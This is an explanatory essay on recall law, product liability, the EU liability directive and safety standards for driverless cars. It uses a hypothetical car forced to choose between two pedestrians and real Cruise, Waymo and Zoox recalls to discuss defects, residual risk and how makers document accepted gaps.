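Under American vehicle safety law, the maker of the narrow-street car might have to recall it even if nobody found a software bug. Different rules apply when an injured pedestrian sues, but they don't require a bug either.

### The definition behind a recall

The federal statute on vehicle recalls defines "defect" circularly, as a term that "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment, so judges had to decide what counts as a defect. In 1975 a federal appeals court in Washington did so in a case about General Motors trucks whose wheels had broken, often under the weight of camper bodies. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures from misuse that the maker could have foreseen. The government could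 prove this from the record of failures, without explaining why the wheels broke.

A defect leads to a recall only if it affects safety, which the statute describes as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A low number of injuries is not a complete defence. In 1977 the same court considered a steering part in old Cadillacs that tended to break at low speed. It held that sudden loss of steering was an unreasonable risk, even though the fault had hurt few people.

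NHTSA explained how it would apply these rules to automated driving in *Safety-Related Defects and Automated Safety Technologies* (2016), which is separate from its short-lived guidance on ethical conflicts. The agency treats software as vehicle equipment, and software that creates an unreasonable risk is defective. To find a defect, NHTSA need not identify the technical cause or wait until someone is hurt. A low probability of harm also counts for less when the possible harm is severe.

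A regulator could therefore argue that driving at 50 km/h past parked vans is a defect, even if the specification allowed it. The same argument is hard to make about going left instead of right, because going right would create just as much risk.

Most recalls of automated driving systems begin with a report from the maker, which must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. The report shows what the company was willing to call a defect, sometimes after pressure from the regulator, and is not a court finding. Cruise wrote that it was acting "in an abundance of caution" in its 2023 recall. Waymo spoke to NHTSA on five days about two minor collisions before it filed its first report of 2024.

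### Seven recalls and what the makers had overlooked

After a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in October 2023, it could either pull over or stay where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose by classifying the collision, using factors such as where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath. Cruise had not made the software reliable for a person lying low on the ground in the car's path. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* describes a similar problem, in which a vehicle moving at less than 0.5 m/s could fail to detect someone lying right beside it.

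The Cruise report also distinguishes an impact the car may have been unable to prevent from a decision it could have made better. The robotaxi braked hard and moved to the right before it hit the woman thrown into its path, and Cruise listed only the pull-over after the collision as a defect. NHTSA was separately investigating whether Cruise's cars exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians in the road, and changing what the cars did after a collision could not settle that question.

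Two months later, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards with its wheels turned, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the software had not accounted for a towed vehicle that stays at an angle instead of following in line behind the truck. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare. Cruise's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* covers a similar problem, in software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles and that Cruise had updated in March 2023.

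In May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a car could do this if its software had given the pole a "low damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole. Of all the recalls, this one involves the software most similar to the cost functions that planners use in emergencies. Even if a planner selects the path with the lowest score, as its programmers intended, the maker may have to recall the car because a number used to calculate that score is wrong.

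Waymo's 2025 school bus recall involved two conflicting aims. Its cars are supposed to wait for a stopped school bus with flashing lights, but also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on. Twelve received citations, though none hit anyone. The cars were not choosing between equally important aims, because the rule about flashing lights clearly takes priority over keeping traffic moving.

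On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The oversight was in how the car responded to the water it had detected. A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had found "an area of improvement" (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*), but Waymo listed the same behaviour under "defect" in its report to NHTSA.

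Waymo's next recall concerned closed freeway lanes. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, or both. Waymo treated the limit of perception and the mistake in ranking hazards as parts of one defect.

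Zoox recalled its fleet in July 2026 after an empty robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene with no cones marking it off. The car braked hard, steered away and stopped, then backed out under remote guidance. The software update improved an "existing capability" to detect smoke, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), so the earlier version could evidently recognise some smoke. Zoox knew of no similar event, but a week earlier the top American vehicle safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

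| Recall | Vehicles | Better action | What the maker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023: struck pedestrian | 950 | Stay still after the impact | Collision software, so that the car would have stayed still |
| Waymo, 2024: towed pickup | 444 | Keep clear of the pickup | Driving software |
| Waymo, 2024: utility pole | 672 | Avoid the pole or stop | Response to poles, and the map |
| Waymo, 2025: school buses | 3,067 | Keep waiting | Priority between waiting and clearing the way |
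| Waymo, 2026: flooded roads | 3,791 | Stop before the water | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy still to come |
| Waymo, 2026: freeway construction | 3,871 | Stay out of the closed lanes | Recognition, priorities and speed |
| Zoox, 2026: heavy smoke | 105 | Avoid the fire scene | Detection of and response to smoke |

None of these recalls concerned a true tie. Each maker could identify something better the car should have done and change the software or operating limits to make that behaviour more likely. If the maker of the narrow-street car filed a report about steering left, it would have to list steering right as the remedy, but there would be equally good grounds for a report with the two directions swapped.

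A repair can fail even when the better action is obvious. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and stopped driving on freeways nationwide, after California had barred its cars from freeways there (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives the company's account). According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo had counted 11 new entries into closed lanes, three of them after it tightened its operating limits on 6 November.

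Waymo filed another recall the same day over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic. One car had correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit a vehicle that had been hidden from it. The software had recognized the signal but did not keep applying it once the officer was out of sight. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA has also reopened the school bus matter because most of the incidents occurred after the remedy.

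### Why every car counts as defective

Makers have to estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. The figure can be low for a mechanical fault, such as a weak seam in one batch of brake hoses. All seven reports in the table list 100%, because the recalled cars ran the same software or had the same limitation, so any of them could have made the same mistake in the same situation. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* attributes the 100% in the flood recall to regulators, but Waymo entered the figure itself.

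The percentage does not show how often the cars fail. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one it reported, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of its 950 systems had driven 50,000 miles a year, a figure chosen for illustration, the fleet would have covered 47.5 million miles a year. Cruise could have expected such a collision between once every 11 weeks and once every two years.

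Ties may be about as rare as the fault behind the Cruise recall, since Waymo's crash reports contained no dilemmas in about 100 million miles. The recall therefore suggests that rarity alone would not protect the maker of the narrow-street car. A stronger defence is that every planner has to settle ties somehow. If choosing arbitrarily between equal harms were itself a defect, all of the maker's cars would have it, and so would every competitor's car and every repaired version. A regulator could still object to a particular method, such as always hitting the person on the right, but it would have to explain why the alternative was safer or fairer.

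### Manufacturing defects and design defects

A recall doesn't decide whether an injured person gets compensation. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because judges do not want to discourage repairs. The claimant has to prove a defect under product liability law, which comes mainly from state courts. Many of these courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute. Its rules come from cases about ordinary products, so applying them to a driverless car involves some guesswork.

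A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a single car leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. A design defect is present in every copy of the product. It exists if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the failure to do so made the product not reasonably safe.

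A coding mistake can count as either a manufacturing defect or a design defect, depending on what is taken as the intended design. For example, a car's code might let it drive at 50 km/h in narrow streets although its designers set a limit of 30. If the designers' document is the intended design, the car departs from it and has a manufacturing defect. If the finished software is the intended design, every car matches it, and the claimant has to prove a design defect, which usually takes expert witnesses and a good deal of money. But the claimant would have an easier case than in most design disputes, because the maker's own document describes the safer alternative.

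The choice between the two adults is not a manufacturing defect under either reading, because the specification had no rule that a car would violate by going left. The exception is when the maker intended a random draw but shipped cars that always go left. Even then, the injured adult would have to show that the mistake caused the injury. American civil courts normally require proof that this is more likely than not, and a fair draw would have spared this adult with a probability of exactly 50%, just short of that standard.

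### Looking for a safer alternative

A design claim about the tie has a similar difficulty. The adult on the left can point out that a car designed to steer right would certainly have prevented the injury. Under the *Restatement*, however, this is not enough if the alternative design would have introduced other dangers of equal or greater size. The court has to consider the product's overall safety, and a car that steers right is as dangerous to the other adult as the original car was to the claimant.

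Another alternative is a car that shuts down when it cannot avoid an accident. Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, recalls an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot that must not harm anyone breaks down because any answer it gives will hurt somebody. He argues that such a car would be impractical and dangerous, since the accident would still happen and would probably be worse. He expects society to want the car to minimise the harm instead, regardless of who was at fault.

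| Alternative design | Whom the car hits in the narrow street | Safer than the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Always steer right in a tie | The other adult | No |
| Draw lots | One of the adults | No, though the risk is more even |
| Brake without steering | Both | No |
| Shut down the driving system | Both, probably harder | No |
| Commit to one side early | One of the adults | Only if the original car keeps switching sides |
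| Approach at 45 km/h | Nobody | Yes |

The slower approach is the only design in the table that would have spared both adults. A court would also want to know whether it was reasonable, given its cost and the risk it removes. Driving 200 m of narrow street at 45 km/h instead of 50 takes 1.6 s longer. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the delay costs about 0.9 cents. If the average collision that the lower speed prevents would do $1 million of damage, slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents at least one collision per 110 million trips or so. These prices are invented, and a real comparison would include the traffic behind the car and any new risks. But the delay is so short that the maker would need very good evidence that people hardly ever step out there to justify not slowing down.

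Extra caution can create its own risks. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes cars whose unexpected braking made them more likely to be hit from behind. A claimant who argues that the car should have been going slower therefore has a better case if it could have slowed gently in advance than if it would have had to brake hard beside every van.

A claimant could also easily argue that the planner that switches sides until it hits both adults is defective. A rule that made it commit early would have spared one of them, and the claimant could prove that such a rule was feasible by pointing to research planners that already keep their paths consistent over time. It is less clear who could sue successfully, because only the adult whom the rule would have spared can easily blame the switching for the injury.

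### What pedestrians may expect

Some states use the older consumer expectations test, either alongside the test for an alternative design or instead of it. Under this older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Pedestrians can rely on product liability law too. In 1969 the California Supreme Court extended it to bystanders, reasoning that they deserve at least as much protection as buyers because buyers can inspect a product or decide against it.

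California limited the test in 1994, in a case about how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a collision. A jury may apply it only if people know from everyday experience how safely the product should perform. That experience may cover the car's braking and speed, but not which of two adults it should hit. The claimant would then have to use California's other test. Under that test, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The maker could easily do so for the choice of side, since no other choice would have lowered the risk, but would find it harder to justify the speed.

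### Inferring a defect from the accident

When a claimant cannot find out what went wrong inside a product, the malfunction doctrine lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents ordinarily result from a defect and the evidence does not point only to other causes. For example, if a driverless car accelerates into a wall on an empty road, the injured passenger does not have to identify the faulty line of code.

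An unavoidable accident is weak evidence for this inference, because cars without defects have them too. A careful human driver could also have hit one of the adults. The inference is stronger if the car did not brake, or if it swerved left and right before hitting both. Recordings can help either side, since they might reveal the switching or show that the two options were equal until the end.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, builds on this doctrine in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He argues that if a coding error makes the driving system malfunction, the maker should be strictly liable, so the claimant need not prove carelessness. If the vehicle crashes while the system is working as designed, the claimant has to show that the design was not reasonably safe or that the warnings were inadequate. Geistfeld would judge the design by the whole fleet's performance.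 In his view, the maker would satisfy its duty on driving performance if testing before sale showed the cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles.

Geistfeld's distinction suits the narrow street well. Strict liability would cover the car with the miscoded speed limit and the car that hesitates because of a programming mistake. The car that steadily steers left in a tie would count as fully working, so one bad outcome would be little evidence about its safety. Geistfeld would still hold a maker responsible for treating passengers and bystanders unequally, so a planner that broke every tie between them in favour of its passengers could still expose its maker to a lawsuit.

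Fleet averages can hide dangerous behaviour, however. A fleet can be twice as safe as human drivers overall and still go too fast past parked vans, because good results on wide roads make up for bad ones in narrow streets. Under recall law, the particular behaviour matters instead. According to Waymo's own data, quoted in the Los Angeles Times report on the flood recall, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, but the company still had to address how they handled flooded roads. A claimant challenging the car's speed in narrow streets would do better to compare it with a slower version of the same car than with an average human driver.

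### The duty to anticipate the case

John Villasenor, an engineer and policy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in his Brookings Institution paper *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014) that existing liability law can cope with driverless cars. He also suggests that a maker may be negligent in its design if it fails to anticipate that a car will have to make decisions in unavoidable accidents. Negligence depends on whether the maker took reasonable care, so a maker can be negligent about a situation it never considered.

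On this view, leaving a gap by oversight is worse than leaving it on purpose. A maker that documented how it looked for a relevant difference between the people involved can show that it anticipated the decision. Those records would help it in court, despite the worry that they could be evidence of premeditation.

But negligence leads to compensation only if it caused the injury. A rule for choosing between the two adults would still have left one of them hurt, so the claimant needs to show that a competent team studying the case would also have noticed the speed and lowered it. That is plausible, because anyone who simulates two people stepping out 15 m ahead sees at once that the car cannot stop in time. Villasenor's argument therefore works better as an objection to careless preparation than to the arbitrary choice.

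### The European Union's new liability directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a crash after that date is not necessarily covered. The directive expressly counts software as a product, so a company that supplies the driving software separately can be liable alongside the carmaker.

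A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although one may help to show what people can expect. The court must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after release, and any recall. An adult in the narrow street could argue that the public is entitled to expect a lower speed. The argument against a car that chose its victim by age would be different, because the EU's approval rules forbid that choice.

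The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It may also have to presume a defect if the technology is so complex that a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

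In the narrow-street case, the planner's scores for each path are relevant evidence and could support the maker's claim that the choice was a near tie. A maker that never recorded the scores has none to disclose or to use in answering a claimant who argues that the car overlooked a clearly better path. The rules on proof therefore give makers a reason to keep detailed records, even though those records could also reveal a mistake.

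A maker has a defence if it can show that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It isn't enough that its own engineers missed it. The relevant period includes the time the product remained under the maker's control, so a company that keeps updating its cars cannot rely only on what was known at release. Member states may withhold this defence for certain kinds of products. The defence might help with a previously unknown weakness in a neural network, but it would hardly help with the narrow-street car's speed, since any engineer can calculate a stopping distance.

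A later improvement does not prove that the earlier version was defective. If the maker of the narrow-street car lowers its speed beside parked vans next year, the injured adult cannot win just by pointing to the new software, but must show that people were entitled to expect the lower speed when the older software was driving the car.

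## Deciding whether to repair the gap or leave it

After a crash like the one in the narrow street, the maker can lower the car's speed, add software for near ties, or change nothing. Changing nothing is sometimes the best choice, because emergency software that reacts to a false alarm can injure people who were in no danger.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, sorts driving scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously.

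| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult waits on the pavement in full view | Two adults step out 15 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h |
| Unknown | A scene that nobody tested but the car happens to handle well | A towed pickup sticking out at an angle, until two Waymo cars hit one |

The maker has to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly. For unknown ones it can only argue from statistics, such as the results of long test drives, that the risk is low enough. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes, the size of each group reflects the number of scenarios, not the risk. One scenario that occurs every day may do more harm than a thousand that hardly ever occur. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are,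 but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. (SOTIF is the industry's abbreviation for "safety of the intended functionality".)

The case of the two adults becomes a known hazard as soon as someone at the manufacturer thinks of it. A manufacturer cannot keep its list of known hazards short by not looking, because the standard requires a systematic search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them.

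The standard is less clear about which part of the case is hazardous. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that it never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on the term. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, including omissions such as failing to adjust speed. That definition covers driving at 50 km/h past parked vans but not going left instead of right.

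### Accepting the risk that remains

Before release, the maker compares the residual risk with an acceptance criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the principles that ISO 21448 offers for setting one. The table applies them to the speed of the narrow-street car.

| Principle | The risk is acceptable if | Speed of 50 km/h |
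|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reducing it further would take unreasonable effort | Probably fails, since slowing down costs so little time |
| Globally at least as good | The new system is at least as safe overall as existing ones | Passes if the whole fleet is safe enough |
| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | Passes if the whole fleet does so |
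| Minimal endogenous mortality | The system adds very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die | Very likely passes |

A maker that chose any of the lower three could accept the speed because its cars do well elsewhere. But the standard, as Putze and colleagues quote it, also requires that no known scenario could lead to "an unreasonable risk for specific road users". This could matter for a fleet that always hits the person on its right, because people who are often on that side bear more of the risk. The maker could answer that even their risk is tiny, but it would at least have to examine that risk.

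ISO 21448 has some legal weight despite being an industry standard. Putze and colleagues report that in Germany a safety assessment that complies with it counts as state of the art.

Some critics refuse to accept any deaths. Waymo said it had a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, and Streetsblog's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) replied that people should be planning for a world in which no car kills anyone. That goal is a good reason to drive more slowly past parked vans, but until makers reach it, their cars still need some response to collisions they can no longer prevent.

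### The safety case

The maker records its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around this document. It lists topics that the maker has to consider and generally requires an explanation for any left out, but it sets no maximum risk. It also calls for independent assessment and for "safety performance indicators", measurements that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds on the road. For example, a maker that claims its cars meet fewer than one near tie per billion miles needs a way to count near ties.

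ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole life of an automated driving system, with requirements on choosing risk acceptance criteria, validating the system against them, monitoring the cars in service, managing software changes and dealing with crashes. A late draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), counts near misses as incidents, so a tie in which the pedestrian jumps clear would belong in the maker's records even though it would never appear in a crash report.

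The document exempts systems that were in use or under development when it came out, which probably includes most of today's robotaxis. A regulator could still ask the maker of an exempt car for the same records. ISO has listed the document for revision since December 2025.

### A repair that does more harm than good

Suppose the maker is considering a special swerve routine for near ties. The figures here are invented. The fleet drives 200 million miles a year and encounters one near tie per billion miles, or 0.2 a year. The routine steers harder than the ordinary planner would and cuts the probability of an injury by 5 percentage points, say from 90% to 85%. It therefore prevents 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 injuries a year, or one per century.

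Sometimes the routine mistakes an ordinary scene for a near tie. If it fires falsely once per 50 million miles, the fleet makes four false swerves a year. If one false swerve in ten injures someone, the routine adds 0.4 injuries a year, 40 times as many as it saves. It breaks even when

false swerves per mile × 0.10 = near ties per mile × 0.05

With one near tie per billion miles, a routine for handling near ties breaks even at one false swerve per 2 billion miles. The maker would do better to leave the gap unless its routine causes false swerves less often than that.

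ISO 21448 contains a precedent for this kind of comparison. Emergency braking systems sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the standard's example requires such false braking to be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. They point out that this is strict because not every false braking leads to a crash, but lenient because emergency braking does not prevent every rear-end collision. The swerve calculation allows for both effects. If the maker had compared only the number of false swerves with the number of near ties, it would have accepted one false swerve per billion miles, twice as many as the full calculation permits.

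The standard's example also lets the maker add a safety factor, which makes sense for a swerve. A false swerve at full speed may injure someone more seriously than a collision after hard braking. The car may also hit someone who was in no danger until it turned, which the duty of care proposed by Chris Gerdes and his colleagues forbids. A safety factor of two would lower the limit to one false swerve per 4 billion miles.

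### When the repair wins

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Injuries saved per year | Injuries added per year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.4 | Leave the gap |
| The routine prevents every injury in a near tie | 0.18 | 0.4 | Leave the gap |
| False swerves happen once per 4 billion miles | 0.01 | 0.005 | Repair, by a tiny margin |
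| Near ties happen once per 10 million miles | 1 | 0.4 | Repair |

Even a perfect response to near ties would not justify the routine, because false alarms are 20 times as common as the cases it is meant for. If the routine were much more reliable, it would do more good than harm, but it would prevent only one injury across the fleet in 200 years. The repair is clearly worthwhile only if near ties are far more common than the maker assumed. With the other figures unchanged, it breaks even at one near tie per 25 million miles.

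This calculation applies to repairs that add a new manoeuvre. It does not justify leaving unrepaired a planner that switches sides until it hits both adults, since the repair, a commitment rule, mostly changes how the car carries out manoeuvres it was already considering. It also doesn't help the maker choose between list order and a random draw, because neither changes the number of injuries. The maker has to base that choice on fairness and ease of investigation.

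A different kind of repair is to slow down beside parked vans. If this avoided only half of the near ties, it would prevent about 0.09 injuries a year, nine times as many as the swerve routine. It would also prevent collisions with people who step out alone, which are surely much more common. When nobody steps out, slowing down delays the passenger by only a second or two. A maker that has good reason to reject the swerve routine may therefore still have no good reason to keep the car at its current speed.

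### How much driving it takes to show that something is rare

The maker cannot simply assert that its routine rarely fires falsely. If false swerves occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, the maker needs this probability to be 5% or less:

N = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a rate below one per billion miles, the fleet would have to drive about 3 billion miles without an event, which would take 15 years at 200 million miles a year. Supporting the break-even rate of one per 2 billion miles would take 6 billion miles, or 30 years.

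The system fails the test if it makes a single false swerve. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the maker may not then extend the test until the numbers look better, because this would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system. Even if the routine's true rate were one false swerve per 20 billion miles, ten times better than necessary, it would still have a 26% chance of failing a 6-billion-mile test by bad luck. Makers also update their software every few weeks or months, so the version at the end of the test would hardly resemble the one at the start.

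A maker can gather some of this evidence without endangering anyone by running the routine with no control over the car and recording when it would have swerved. Engineers can also estimate the rate of false swerves in steps. Suppose the software wrongly detects a near tie once per million miles, and a later check prevents a swerve in all but one in 2,000 of those cases. The car would then swerve falsely once per 2 billion miles. To support the one-in-2,000 figure, the maker needs about 6,000 false detections without a swerve. Collecting them on the road would take the same 6 billion miles, so working in steps saves time only if older recordings or simulations can supply them. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the maker must then show that the old data are equivalent to what the current system would encounter. They assess ten ways of reducing the mileage and find none that can fully replace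 testing on the road.

By the same arithmetic, a maker that claims near ties occur only once per billion miles would need 3 billion miles without one to support the claim. The decision can still be sound if it holds at a much higher rate. Waymo's crash reports show no dilemmas in about 100 million miles, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 100 million. At that rate, the example fleet would meet six a year and the routine would save 0.3 injuries, still fewer than the 0.4 it adds. Crash reports miss the cases in which nobody was hurt, so the true number of near ties could be higher, but the maker can calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision.

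### Writing the gap down

A maker that decides to leave the gap should record what the car will do in it. For the narrow street, the entry might look like this:

| Item | What the entry states |
|---|---|
| Braking | The car brakes fully at once, while the planner is still choosing a side |
| Commitment | The car keeps to its side unless the other becomes better by a stated margin |
| Personal features | The planner does not use age, sex, or physical or mental constitution to choose between people |
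| Tie-breaking rule | The car makes one random draw per emergency if the scores differ by less than a stated amount |
| Log | The car stores every candidate path with its score and margin of error, the draw and the software version |
| Reopening | The maker reviews the decision after the events listed in the entry, and on a fixed date in any case |

The maker could choose a different tie-breaking rule, as long as the entry states it. The entry should also contain the estimate of how often near ties occur, the repairs the maker considered, the reasons for rejecting them, and the names of the people who approved the decision.

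The conditions for reopening the decision should include numerical thresholds. In the invented example, the expected rate is 0.2 near ties a year across the fleet, so the chance of at least one in any year is about 18%. The maker should examine a single near tie but need not conclude that its estimate was wrong. Two within one year have a probability of only about 2%, so they should trigger a new estimate. Other good reasons to reopen the decision are a swerve routine that meets the break-even rate, a move into narrower streets, and a change in the law. ISO 21448 requires the maker to monitor its cars in service, which can include checking its pre-release estimate of residual risk.

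The car may behave the same way in the first crash whether or not anyone recorded the gap, but without a record an investigator will have much less evidence. List order may have settled the choice without anyone knowing. The maker cannot show that it compared the two adults or considered a lower speed, and no one has decided what would count as a warning. An unrecorded gap is not necessarily a bug, since the maker could not have foreseen everything, but the maker can no longer claim to have left it open on purpose.

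Documenting a bad decision does not make it acceptable. A maker could call the speed of 50 km/h an accepted gap and fill in every row of the table. A reviewer should therefore first check whether a practicable change earlier in the drive would have avoided the choice, which is also the European Commission expert group's condition for accepting a car's behaviour in a dilemma.

### Who should decide

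Accepting a gap is a moral decision, and critics can fairly object to a company making it alone. The draft ISO/TS 5083 defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". In practice, the company that wants to sell rides interprets those concepts. After the first deaths involving automated driving, Burton and colleagues called for a wider discussion to reach consensus on how much residual risk is acceptable.

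American regulators' 2016 policy, which they soon replaced, called for manufacturers to develop algorithms for such conflicts openly, with input from federal and state regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. Streetsblog USA's *Will U.S. DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safer* (2016) quotes the passage.

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving car project, wrote *Yikes* (2016) partly in response to that policy. He proposed a different division of labour, in which makers would ask policymakers to rule on problems that are not rare. A maker that followed a ruling would have met its duty of care. For sufficiently rare problems, makers would have no duty to go to extraordinary lengths, such as building new sensors to tell whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet. They could publish a simple approach if they wished, and in the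 early years almost no answer would count as wrong.

Templeton argues mainly that delaying automated cars would lead to more deaths. Suppose the cars halve road deaths, and one death in 1,000 involves a choice of victims. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, a one-year delay would lead to 500 more deaths, while perfect choices would save at most one life a year, so it would take at least 500 years to make up for the delay. This is a strong argument against holding back a safer car until philosophers agree, but it hardly applies to work that a maker can do after release, which Templeton himself recommends.

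His proposal fits the narrow street fairly well. A near tie is rare, and braking, committing to a side and logging the result need no new sensors. But somebody has to decide what counts as rare, and the company holds most of the data. Templeton guessed that a serious crash in which a driver could choose whom to hit happens once in hundreds of billions of miles, and he asked for research because nobody had measured the rate. Limiting the duty of care would also make it harder for an injured pedestrian to win compensation from a maker that had followed a poor ruling.

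It is also unclear who would give the rulings in the United States. According to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026), the federal government traditionally oversees vehicle safety, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use, but officials are still arguing over how this applies to robotaxis. Germany and the European Union have settled more of the question by legally barring makers from choosing victims by personal characteristics.

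A regulator could make a company's decision less private without choosing between left and right itself. It could require makers to submit their entries for accepted gaps, check the estimates against data from several fleets, and publish the tie-breaking rules. The company would still do the engineering, but it would have to defend its acceptance criterion to people who do not profit from faster trips, which matters more for how fast the car drives than for how it breaks ties.

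### Average safety and exceptional cases

A maker may also defend a gap by pointing out that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. In his 2026 call for clear rules, Tsipursky accepts that this is progress, citing an insurance industry study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. But he objects that such figures do not show how a car behaves in exceptional cases.

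He wants the federal performance standards that NHTSA is developing to cover those cases as well as everyday driving skill. The car should recognise that it has left familiar conditions, take a tested default action and let authorised people intervene. Makers should define what a remote helper may do and log each intervention. Cities and the public should get a plain-language "safety contract" describing how the cars behave in predictable exceptions.

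European and international rules leave a similar problem unresolved. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving performance as their baseline, and that it remains unclear how manufacturers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

One reply is that a good safety case already checks specific situations as well as average performance. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes separate acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle and for individual scenarios, and the condition about specific road users in ISO 21448 has a similar purpose. If a maker set a criterion for narrow streets with parked vans, a vehicle that drove too fast on those streets would fail it, even with a good record on wide roads. However, criteria can become too narrow. If a maker needed separate statistical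 proof for the case of two adults at the same distance, it would again need billions of miles of testing.

Tsipursky's and Templeton's proposals conflict less than they seem to. Tsipursky's exceptions, such as emergency scenes, happen often enough to test and usually have a better answer, so Templeton would probably send many of them to policymakers for a ruling. A near tie leaves no time for a remote helper, but it can have a tested default. A regulator could put two identical dummies in front of the car and check that it brakes at once, stays on one side and logs its scores. Which dummy the car hit in a single run would not matter, but if it hit the right-hand one in all 50 runs of a test, the regulator could compare that result with the tie-breaking rule in the maker's entry.
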